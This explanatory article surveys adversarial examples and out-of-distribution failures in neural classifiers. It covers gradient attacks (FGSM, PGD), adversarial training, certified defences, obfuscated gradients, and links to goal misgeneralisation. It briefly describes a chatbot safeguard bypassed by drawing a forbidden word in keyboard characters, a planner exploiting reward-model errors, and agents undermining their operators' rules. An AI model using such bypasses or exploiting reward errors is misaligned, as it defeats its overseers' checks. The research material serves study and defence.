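# Adversarial examples, out-of-distribution failures and AI misalignment

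## The two kinds of failure and how they differ

Adversarial examples and out-of-distribution failures are two ways neural networks go wrong after doing well in testing. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered slightly so that the network makes a mistake a person would not. An out-of-distribution failure is a mistake on a kind of input that was absent or very rare in training, such as a scan from a new make of hospital machine, and can happen without anyone intending it.

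Both kinds of failure have since become evidence in a larger argument about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its designers did not intend. Mislabelling a photograph is very different from pursuing a wrong goal, and some of the disagreement about how the two are connected comes from people using the same words for different failures.

### What a classifier learns and what a test measures

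A classifier assigns each input a label from a fixed list. A computer stores a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel, so a classifier for such images is a function *f* that takes *m* numbers and returns one of *k* labels. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used in much of the early research, *m* is 784 and *k* is 10. Most classifiers compute a probability for every label and return the most probable one.

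Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 on the right digit gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The training procedure moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with new examples many thousands of times. An attacker wants to know how the loss changes with each pixel, and the same mathematics gives that rate when the weights are held fixed.

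The training distribution is the range of inputs from which developers draw training examples, together with how often each kind of input occurs. To test a classifier, they hold back some examples from the same source and measure the fraction it classifies correctly. This fraction estimates the classifier's average accuracy, with each kind of input weighted by how common it is. Suppose the classifier is wrong on every member of some set B, which has a probability of one in a billion under the training distribution. These errors lower its average accuracy by only a billionth, and a test set of ordinary size will almost certainly not contain any member of B. If the inputs are then drawn from a different distribution, in which half fall in B, accuracy cannot exceed 50%, even though the classifier has not changed and the old test score is still valid for the training distribution.

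In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a very simple model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the images. When they shifted each pixel of those images by up to a quarter of the brightness range, in the direction that increased the loss, the error rate rose to 99%.

### Two meanings of "adversarial example"

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image *x* that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label *l*, and looked for the smallest change *r* that would make the network label *x* + *r* as *l* while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. For AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, they altered a random selection of pictures so that the network labelled them "ostrich", although they looked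 the same to a person. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

This narrow sense requires that the change stay within a stated limit and that the input still mean the same to a person. Researchers call the limit the perturbation budget, write it as ε, and use a norm to measure the size of the change. Under the norm that Goodfellow and colleagues used, no pixel may change by more than ε. An ε of 0.007 was enough to make GoogLeNet, another image network, misclassify an image. That change corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image and is invisible. For the MNIST digits, they allowed an ε of 0.25. A person can easily see that change, but MNIST images are essentially ink or no ink, and people read the altered digits without difficulty.

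A small change is an imperfect stand-in for one that preserves meaning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a chatbot that refused a request containing a forbidden word but complied when the word was drawn using keyboard characters. The change was large when measured in characters, but a reader would understand both requests the same way.

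In the broad sense, an adversarial example is any input that someone chooses in order to make a model fail. Vassilev and colleagues' glossary similarly defines it as a modified input that makes a model misclassify or misbehave in use. Their definition doesn't limit the modification or use human judgement as a standard. Most of their cases from outside the laboratory are adversarial examples in this broad sense. During the second half of 2020, the face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks by people who wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. In another case, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. They identified 100 adversarial examples, for which the attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation.

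People who use "adversarial example" in different senses can disagree even though both are right. One person may call adversarial examples a laboratory curiosity because real fraudsters do not compute gradients, while another cites the 80,000 attempts as evidence that attacks happen in practice. The same confusion affects discussions of defences. A model that withstands every change below 0.007 per pixel may still be fooled by a wig, which its developers never claimed it would withstand.

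Confusing the two senses of "adversarial example" is most misleading when people draw conclusions about what a network has learned. A good deepfake might fool a human clerk as well as a machine, in which case the machine's error doesn't show that it recognizes faces differently from people. An image that only the machine classifies as an ostrich does reveal a difference. It therefore helps to use "adversarial example" alone for the narrow sense and to add "in the broad sense" when referring to any deliberately chosen input.

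### When the world changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was trained on and those it receives in use. Statisticians classify it by which part of the problem changes. In what follows, *x* is the input and *y* is its correct label.

In the first form, the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes, but the rule that links inputs to labels, *p*(*y* | *x*), stays the same. For example, a hospital buys a new scanner that produces grainier images, but what counts as a tumour doesn't change. The classifier has to apply the same rule to kinds of images for which it had few or no training examples.

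The second form is a change in class frequencies, *p*(*y*), while each class keeps the same appearance. This can make a detector's alarms much less reliable, even though the detector treats any given program exactly as before. For example, a detector might catch 90% of malicious programs and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. About 95% of its alarms are correct when half of all programs are malicious, but only about 15% are correct when one program in a hundred is malicious.

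In the third form, *p*(*y* | *x*) changes, so the correct label for the same input changes too. For example, an applicant whose income and debt made them a safe borrower before interest rates doubled is a risky one afterwards. Even a network that learned the old rule perfectly now gives wrong answers, and the fault lies more in the outdated data than in how well the network learned it.

An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that appears very rarely or never in the training distribution. Vassilev and colleagues use the term more broadly, for data collected at a different time from the training data and possibly under different conditions. Taken literally, their definition covers nearly every input a system receives after release, including a photograph taken the next morning with the same camera. The first definition is stricter and more useful, though it doesn't specify how rare an input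 must be.

### Who chose the input, and how far it lies from the training data

Two questions about the input classify these failures better than the labels "adversarial" and "out-of-distribution" do. The first is whether the input came from a search against the model or occurred without one. The second is how far the input is from the training data. Either kind of input can be near the training data or far from it, so there are four combinations.

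| | Near the training data | Far from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **A search against the model selected it** | A photograph with invisible changes that the classifier labels "ostrich" | An image that looks like static and that the classifier confidently labels "ostrich" |
| **The world supplied it** | An ordinary, unaltered photograph of a dog that the classifier takes for a cat | A road under heavy snow, seen by a system that trained on summer roads |

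Szegedy and colleagues penalised their search for moving away from the original picture. If the search has no such penalty and starts from random pixels, adjusting them to raise the probability of "ostrich", it can end on static in which a person sees nothing. A person would answer "none of these", but an ordinary classifier has no such label. The static is an adversarial example only in the broad sense, because nobody has disguised an ostrich or a bus.

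The misread dog is the most ordinary of the four failures, since every classifier with less than perfect test accuracy makes such errors. But natural photographs can also belong in the row above if someone searches for ones that cause errors. If a researcher runs a million unaltered pictures through a model and keeps only those it gets wrong, the model's low accuracy on that collection doesn't show how often it fails in use.

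A comparison on MNIST is evidence that the two questions are separate. Szegedy and colleagues altered the training images of a small network in two ways. Changes found by search, with an average size of 0.058, made the network misclassify every image. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused a 5% error rate. Even under noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, about half were still classified correctly. The direction of a change therefore mattered more than its size, and random sampling almost never finds the harmful directions in a space of 784 dimensions.

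Whether an adversarial example counts as out-of-distribution depends partly on whether one measures its distance from the training data by pixels or by probability. An image can be close to a training image pixel by pixel and still be one that the training distribution would practically never produce. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as lying in such low-probability "pockets" around ordinary inputs. In the table, "near" refers to pixel distance.

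Security researchers mostly study failures caused by an adversary. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude other failures, such as plain inaccuracy. That is reasonable for a manual on attacks, but a reader who knows only the attack literature has seen only the adversarial failures in the top row of the table.

### Misalignment and incompetence

None of the four examples is a case of misalignment, because misalignment requires a goal and a classifier that labels a bus "ostrich" does not have one. A system has a goal in this sense if it keeps steering towards the same outcome when obstacles and starting points change, which need not imply an inner life.

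A warehouse robot might learn to carry parcels to the loading bay in a building where the bay is always beside a green door. Its owners then move it to a building where the green door leads to a stairwell. If the robot hits a shelf and spins its wheels, that is a capability failure, meaning that it behaves incompetently in a new situation. If it steers around every shelf and stacks the parcels in the stairwell, it has kept its skills but is using them to pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The owners can tell the two failures apart by moving the green door and watching whether the robot follows it.

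The distinction matters because progress affects the two failures differently. Better navigation fixes the first robot, but it makes the second one fill the stairwell faster. An argument that capable systems will be dangerous needs examples of the second kind of failure. A long list of the first kind does not support it, however alarming each one is.

Official vocabulary blurs this distinction somewhat. Vassilev and colleagues list "misaligned outputs" among the results of attacks on generative systems, so in their scheme an outsider causes the misalignment. NIST's January 2026 call for evidence, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, is closer to alignment researchers' usage. It separates the risks of hostile inputs and tampered models from the risk that a model does harm without any hostile input, for instance because it pursues "misaligned objectives".

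NIST is revising its taxonomy. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), is dated 9 November and open for comment until 18 December. It refers to "SI systems", short for "super intelligence", but the term does not imply any level of ability. An executive order has told US agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. A more substantial change is the draft's focus on attacks on agentic systems, which plan and act on their own. NIST (2026) describes these attacks as central to the draft and has added a separate index for them. Separate federal guidance, also described by ExecutiveGov, covers agents that undermine their operators' rules without being instructed to. This category is based on behaviour, so an agent could fall into it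 through either a wrong goal or clumsiness.

### Two inferences from errors to goals

Two arguments try to cross the gap between mistaken labels and mistaken goals, and they use the failures differently.

The older view holds that such errors show a network has not learned our concepts. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label", and compared them to a Potemkin village, a row of painted fronts with no houses behind them. A person's concept gives an image and its slightly altered copy the same label, but the network gives them different labels. On this view, the network therefore follows some other rule, which agrees with the concept on typical data and departs from it elsewhere. The argument extends to misalignment only if a system that learns "be helpful" or "do no harm"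 from examples also learns a near-copy of the concept, and acts on that copy where the two differ. Goodfellow and colleagues did not discuss this premise.

The disagreement proves only that the two rules differ somewhere. It may prove more, depending on how the network's rule works and whether better training can bring the two together. Goodfellow and colleagues were fairly hopeful that better training could. They argued that deep networks can at least represent functions that resist small changes, but that ordinary training does not require them to learn one.

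The other inference, which doesn't depend on any view about concepts, is that a powerful optimiser will seek out such errors. Suppose a system chooses its plans using a reward model, a network trained to predict how good people would judge an outcome to be, and one plan in 100,000 gets a wildly inflated score. A system that picks a plan at random will almost never pick one of these. A system that scores a million random plans and takes the best almost certainly will, because about ten of them will have inflated scores and rank at the top. The system's own search finds these errors as an attacker would, even if nobody intends harm.

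The MNIST comparison gives this some support, since search always found errors that random noise never produced. But the search could change each pixel freely, whereas a system that acts in the world has to find actions that lead to the inputs its reward model misjudges. Such actions may be hard to find or may not exist.

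## Finding adversarial examples and training against them

An attack on an image classifier can change every pixel freely. Researchers have worked on this narrow problem for more than a decade, and they can measure progress on it more precisely than on most other questions about how networks fail.

### Searching with the gradient

Szegedy and colleagues ran their 2013 search for the smallest harmful change *r* with a slow, general-purpose optimiser. The exact minimum is too hard to compute, so for an image *x* and a wrong label *l* they minimised

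*c* · |*r*| + loss(*x* + *r*, *l*)

The first term grows with the size of the change, and the second falls as the network becomes more confident in the wrong label. The researchers tried different values of the constant *c* until they found a small change that still made the network give the wrong label. They found one for every image on every network they studied.

Many of the changes also worked on networks other than the one they were computed for. When digits were altered to mislead a classifier with two layers of 200 units, a classifier with layers of 100 units misclassified 20.3% of them. An attacker who can't get a network's weights can therefore train a substitute, compute changes against it and use them on the original network. Researchers call this a black-box attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights.

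Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the slow search with one gradient calculation per image:

*x*_adv = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*, *y*))

Here θ stands for the weights, *y* is the correct label and *L* is the loss. ∇ₓ*L* lists the rate at which the loss rises with each pixel. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each rate, so every pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The attack can ignore the sizes of the rates because ε limits each pixel separately, so changing an unimportant pixel less wouldn't allow a larger change to an important one.

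A linear classifier shows how much the direction of a change matters. A computer stores a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the classifier multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and labels the image "cat" if the total is above zero. With ε set to 8/255, or about 0.031, an attacker can lower every number that has a positive weight by ε and raise every number that has a negative weight by ε. Each change lowers the total by 0.01 × 0.031, so all 3,072 changes together lower it by about 0.96.

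If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, most of the shifts cancel. The typical change in the score is then proportional to the square root of 3,072, about 55, and comes to 0.017. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a cat, the aligned change takes a 60% probability down to 36%, while a typical random one moves it by less than half a percentage point. The gap widens with image size. In a standard ImageNet photograph, which has 150,528 numbers, the aligned change is 388 times as large as the typical random one.

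Goodfellow and colleagues also used this arithmetic to explain why adversarial examples exist, which is more contentious than using it to generate attacks. The sign method is exact for a two-class linear model. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so one large step can overshoot. Even so, on MNIST digits with an ε of 0.25, the method made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of the test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

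Projected gradient descent (PGD) handles the curvature by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*ₜ, *y*)))

The attacker starts from a random point within ε of the original image and moves every pixel by a small amount α. The projection Π then moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the permitted range. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used an ε of 8 brightness steps out of 255 for small colour photographs, with an α of 2 and 7 to 20 repetitions.

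A search like this could get stuck on a low peak of the loss and miss a much higher one. To test how likely this was, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different peaks, about as far apart as random points would be, but the peaks were almost equally high, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They admitted that an isolated higher peak could still exist, since their searches would have been unlikely to find it.

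### Training on the worst case

Mądry and colleagues then wrote attack and defence as one problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

The set *S* contains every change the attacker may make, here any change of at most ε per pixel, and E is the average over the training distribution. Without the "max", this is ordinary training. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the permitted change that most increases the current network's loss. In the outer minimisation, the developer chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that change.

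In practice, the developer alternates between attacking the network and training it. For each batch of training images, PGD produces altered copies that the current network misclassifies or nearly misclassifies. The developer keeps the correct labels and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered copies. The developer has to run the attack again for each batch because images altered earlier may no longer cause errors once the weights have changed.

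This procedure has a mathematical gap. The weight update treats the altered image as fixed, although the worst alteration depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attacker has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds here, because the networks' loss has kinks and the attacker only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment instead, and observed that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

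The quality of the inner search matters a great deal. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an equal mixture of clean images and images altered by their one-step method. Its error rate on one-step attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though it was still highly confident in its remaining mistakes. When they trained on random noise of the same maximum size, the error rate stayed between 86% and 91%, as expected from the linear example, where random changes tend to cancel out. But Mądry and colleagues found that with large budgets, a network trained on one-step attacks learns to handle only that narrow family of images and has no resistance to PGD.

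Their own networks did better. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, clean accuracy was 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training with PGD. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the adversarially trained network classified 93.2% of images correctly under one 40-step attack and 89.3% when the attacker could make twenty attempts of 100 steps each.

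The weights were the same in each of these comparisons, and the score fell because the attack was stronger. Robust accuracy, strictly defined, counts an image as correct only if no permitted change fools the network, and nobody can check every change. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that any measured figure is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack could lower. The same problem weakens the guarantee in the min-max formula. If the worst-case loss on an image is small, no permitted attack on it can succeed, but PGD finds only the highest loss it can reach, which may be lower than the true worst case.

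### What adversarial training costs

Seven attack steps and one weight update require eight forward and backward passes through the network, where ordinary training requires one, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation. The network also has to be larger. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some ended up giving every image the same label, although the same networks learned well from unaltered images. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that needing a larger network further increases the computation relative to ordinary training.

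Developers can save most of this computation by going back to a single attack step and adding random noise to stop the network from adapting to the attack. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares one such method, N-FGSM, with ten-step training on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. With a budget of 8/255, N-FGSM reached a robust accuracy of 22.68%, close to the 23.78% for ten-step training. But the single-step method can fail with larger budgets. With a budget of 32/255, N-FGSM fell to 0%, while ten-step training kept 4.13%.

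A second drawback of adversarial training is that it can lower accuracy on clean images. In the early MNIST experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues found that it reduced a network's clean error rate from 0.94% to 0.84%, but on harder images accuracy fell. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the robust models on the main public leaderboard with ordinarily trained models of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, 17.47 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.52 points on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes.

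On CIFAR-10, that difference means the error rate on ordinary photographs rises from about 5% to about 12.5%. About half of Bunzel's comparisons use a related architecture because nobody has published a figure for the exact one, but all the ImageNet comparisons use the same architecture. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models also had extra training data, which probably makes the increase in error look smaller than it is.

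Adversarial training also protects poorly against changes outside the set *S*, because the inner search covers only changes within *S*. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained with a budget of 0.3, lost accuracy sharply when the attacker's budget was slightly larger. Similarly, training against changes with a cap on each pixel gives only limited protection against changes with a cap on their total length.

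*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, shows that adversarially trained networks can do much worse than an ordinary one in simulated fog. On a thousand CIFAR-10 images under the thickest fog, the ordinary network was right 74.4% of the time, while three adversarially trained networks were right 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% of the time. Fog is an unusually bad case for them, and the paper reports that adversarial training helps on average across the blurs, noises and weather effects in the same test set. Still, a developer who looked only at robust accuracy, which measures performance against an attacker, would have picked a worse network for a foggy road.

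### Guarantees from random noise

Some defences avoid the uncertainty about stronger attacks by proving that no attack within a certain distance can succeed. The best known is randomised smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave it a rigorous basis. The method takes an existing classifier, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label.

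Suppose the most common label has a probability of at least *p_A* under this noise, and every other label has a probability of at most *p_B*. The returned label is then certain to stay the same for any change to the image shorter than

*R* = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p_A*) − Φ⁻¹(*p_B*))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The radius *R* is a Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. With σ = 0.5, *p_A* = 0.9 and *p_B* = 0.1, the values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, and *R* is 0.64.

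The proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of an image and the noisy copies of its altered version. The two distributions have the same shape and slightly different centres, so if the network gives 90% of the first set a certain label, it must give many of the second set the same label. In the worst case, that label's share falls to Φ(1.28 − *d*/σ), where *d* is the length of the change and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0.5, the share is 74% for a change of length 0.32 and 50% for one of length 0.64, at which point another label could become the most common. The proof doesn't depend on how the network works inside, so it holds for networks of any size and against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

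The guarantee takes a lot of computation and covers only small changes. Cohen and colleagues estimated *p_A* from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. They certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5. A change of that length, spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph, moves each value by only a third of one brightness step. On CIFAR-10, changing every value by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, far beyond the radius of 0.64 in the worked example. More noise would enlarge the radius if *p_A* stayed the same, but *p_A* falls because the classifier is less accurate on noisier images.

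### Why published defences failed

Most defences have no proof that they work, and the evidence for them is that a gradient attack failed. But a defence can make the gradient useless without removing the inputs that fool the network. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to one of 16 levels before passing the image on. A very small change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started, even though images that fool the network still exist within the budget.

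In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from a leading conference, ICLR 2018. All nine were claimed to withstand white-box attackers, but without proof. Seven relied on misleading gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the budget given in each defence's paper. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others.

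The attacks were fairly simple. Athalye and colleagues attacked defences that used an operation such as rounding by running the image forward through the defence as normal, but calculating the gradient as though the operation returned its input unchanged. Rounding changes an image only slightly, so this gradient is roughly right, and an attack that takes many steps doesn't need an exact one.

Other defences transformed each image at random, which gave the attacker a different gradient on every run, so Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws. A few defences cleaned the image with a long optimisation loop, and a gradient traced back through so many operations tends to shrink to nothing or grow without limit. Athalye and colleagues avoided tracing the gradient through the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

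The two defences that did not rely on misleading gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network was still 47% accurate under attack, close to what they had claimed. The other defence, which trained partly on adversarial examples prepared in advance, was 15% accurate against perturbations limited to half the size.

Athalye and colleagues also listed what to expect when an attack works properly. If any of these expectations fails, the attack is probably faulty. One-step attacks should not beat many-step attacks, and an attacker without the model's weights should not beat one who has them. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient search missed. An attack should succeed more often when the attacker can make larger changes to the picture, and it should always succeed when the changes are unlimited, since the attacker could turn every picture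 into the same grey square.

Passing every check on this list doesn't prove that a defence is robust, though researchers began to treat it as proof. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence which injects noise into the network can pass all five checks even when its apparent strength comes from misleading gradients. No number of failed attacks can prove that a defence works, because a single successful one would refute it.

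Nicholas Carlini, one of the three who re-tested the ICLR defences, gives a later example in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A defence published at a top security conference had a clean accuracy of about 92%. When he ran the paper's own attack on a sample of images, accuracy rose to 100%, when an attack should lower it. He changed one character in the code to reverse the direction of the search, and accuracy fell to 5%. Carlini presents this as a single anecdote, and he could have picked an unusually weak paper. The ICLR re-test is better evidence of how widespread the problem was, because it covered every defence at one conference that met its criteria.

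### A common test and the current scores

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 in response to this record. It runs a fixed set of four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists them as APGD-CE, APGD-DLR, FAB and Square Attack. The two APGD attacks are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically, so a researcher can't accidentally weaken them by choosing a poor one.

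The four attacks in AutoAttack search for adversarial examples in different ways. APGD-CE uses the ordinary loss, whose gradient almost vanishes when a network is extremely confident. APGD-DLR compares the correct label's score with the highest score among the other labels, on a scale that doesn't change when the network multiplies all its scores by a constant. FAB looks for the smallest change to the input that changes the predicted label. Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It doesn't use gradients, so a defence can't mislead it by corrupting them.

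RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank published models. Croce and colleagues admit only defences that have usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop, unless they come with a proof. These rules exclude the tricks that Athalye and colleagues exposed. They allow the same test to be used on every model, but they also exclude sound defences that use randomness and have no proof.

By late 2020, RobustBench listed four defences with a clean accuracy of about 89% or more and a robust accuracy of 1.35% or less. Two of them had been presented at major conferences after the ICLR re-test. In the same table, Mądry and colleagues' method had a robust accuracy of 44.04%, slightly below the figure they had reported, and the best model had 65.87%.

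Even AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness. Bunzel reports a CIFAR-10 model with a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack alone, which would be the highest on record. Croce and colleagues, who list each model's lowest accuracy under any known attack, put the same model in second place at 73.10%. For an ImageNet model built by the same method, the two figures are 62.12% and 58.92%.

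The table shows the most robust models on RobustBench, with the best clean accuracy that Bunzel found for any ordinary model.

| Images | Budget (ε) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 91.00% |

The CIFAR-10 model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked it first in June 2026. The ImageNet model comes from a paper first posted in December 2023. In July 2026, Bunzel found nothing on the leaderboard newer than 2024, though researchers may have reported better results elsewhere. A developer who wants more clean accuracy can combine a robust network with an ordinary one. The highest-ranked model of this kind reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 81.48% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy on ImageNet.

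Carlini says the field has reached a plateau after some 9,000 papers. Progress seems to have slowed markedly. On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy rose by about 22 points from Mądry and colleagues' model to the best one in late 2020, then by about 8 points up to 2024, with some of the later gain coming from larger networks. The lack of new entries since then might mean that the problem has become very hard or that researchers have moved on to other problems. An attacker can still fool the best listed model on more than a quarter of CIFAR-10 images with changes that would rarely mislead a person.

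### Whether small changes are the right test

All these scores are for an attacker who may change every pixel, but only slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that few real attackers fit this description. Somebody who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it. A spammer can write a completely different message, as long as it still sells the product. Papers on defences often opened with security concerns like these, then studied attackers limited in ways those concerns did not justify. Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to start by specifying what a particular attacker knows, wants and can change.

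They also described an attacker who tries unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training can make a classifier more vulnerable to this attack. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network misclassified 12.7% of unaltered images, compared with 4.8% for the ordinarily trained network, so this attacker would find errors more than twice as often. The criticism is convincing as a point about security, since the fraudsters who attacked ID.me's face checks did not keep within the 8/255 limit on pixel changes.

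Carlini largely accepts it. His standard illustration is a photograph of a cat that a classifier labels "guacamole" after an invisible change. "This is not a real threat," he says, but he thinks the example matters because it exposes something basic about how these models behave. On this view, the budget is kept small so that the correct answer is indisputable and any change of answer is the network's mistake. Mądry and colleagues similarly chose their set *S* as a first approximation to images that look alike, and called for better approximations.

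Strict rules also make it possible to prove a defence wrong. Athalye and colleagues could refute seven papers because each specified how to measure changes to an image and how large they could be. A claim that a classifier withstands "realistic" attacks would have been too vague to refute this way. So the small-change test is a poor guide to which product is safe against criminals, but failing it is good evidence that a network doesn't respond to images as people do.

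Passing the test would be weaker evidence. Carlini argues that an adversary is a good way to estimate the worst case, because if someone trying to cause a failure can't, chance won't either. The argument applies only to inputs the adversary was free to choose. The networks that did so badly in fog had resisted many attacks within 8/255, but the fog changed their inputs by more than that without anyone searching for a failure.

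## Why adversarial examples exist

Researchers have not agreed on why such small changes fool networks. Proposed explanations attribute the errors to the network's arithmetic, the training images, the number of those images, the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, or the way a network stores what it has learned. A good explanation also has to account for transfer, the tendency of an image made to fool one network to fool others.

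### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linearity. If a deep network behaves almost linearly near an image, tiny pixel changes add up as they do in a linear classifier. Their best evidence was that their one-step attack, which is ideal only against a linear model, worked well on deep networks.

Later results fit the linear explanation less well. Against a linear network, an attack that takes many small steps does no better than one that takes a single large step. But Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network did clearly worse under many steps than under one, and Salvatore and colleagues count the advantage of repeated steps against that explanation. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues also note in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust. Linearity explains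 how slight sensitivity to thousands of pixels can add up, but not why training makes networks sensitive to changes that mean nothing to a person.

### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial changes are meaningful because they alter patterns that predict the label. Suppose a faint texture has a strength of about +0.01 in photographs of cats and −0.01 in photographs of dogs, and varies by only 0.002 within each group. The texture identifies the animal almost perfectly, yet an attacker can reverse it with a change of 0.02, which nobody would see. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor visible features such as ears over the texture.

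To make this precise, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

and robustly useful if it still points to the right class after the worst permitted change δ:

E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

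A non-robust feature helps predict an image's label, but an attacker can change the image so that the feature no longer predicts the label, or even predicts the wrong one.

Their main experiment tested whether a network could learn to classify ordinary images from non-robust features alone. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, picked a target class, and ran 100 steps of PGD to make an ordinarily trained network give the image the target label. The total change had a length of at most 0.5, equivalent to changing each pixel value by about two brightness steps. They then gave the altered image the target label, so the new training set might include a picture labelled "frog" that a person would still see as a dog. Finally, they trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

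They did this in two ways, picking the target class at random or always using the next class in the list. They also repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet with its classes grouped into nine. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
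| Altered images, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% is stronger evidence than the 63.3%, because that network could score well only by using the faint patterns that PGD had added. Every dog in its training set had the label "frog", so a network that learned from visible shapes would call dogs frogs in the test and get almost everything wrong. With random targets, small changes to visible features could have contributed a little to the 63.3%. When Ilyas and colleagues built the same two sets by attacking an adversarially trained network, the 63.3% fell to 25.2% and the 43.7% fell to 5.8%.

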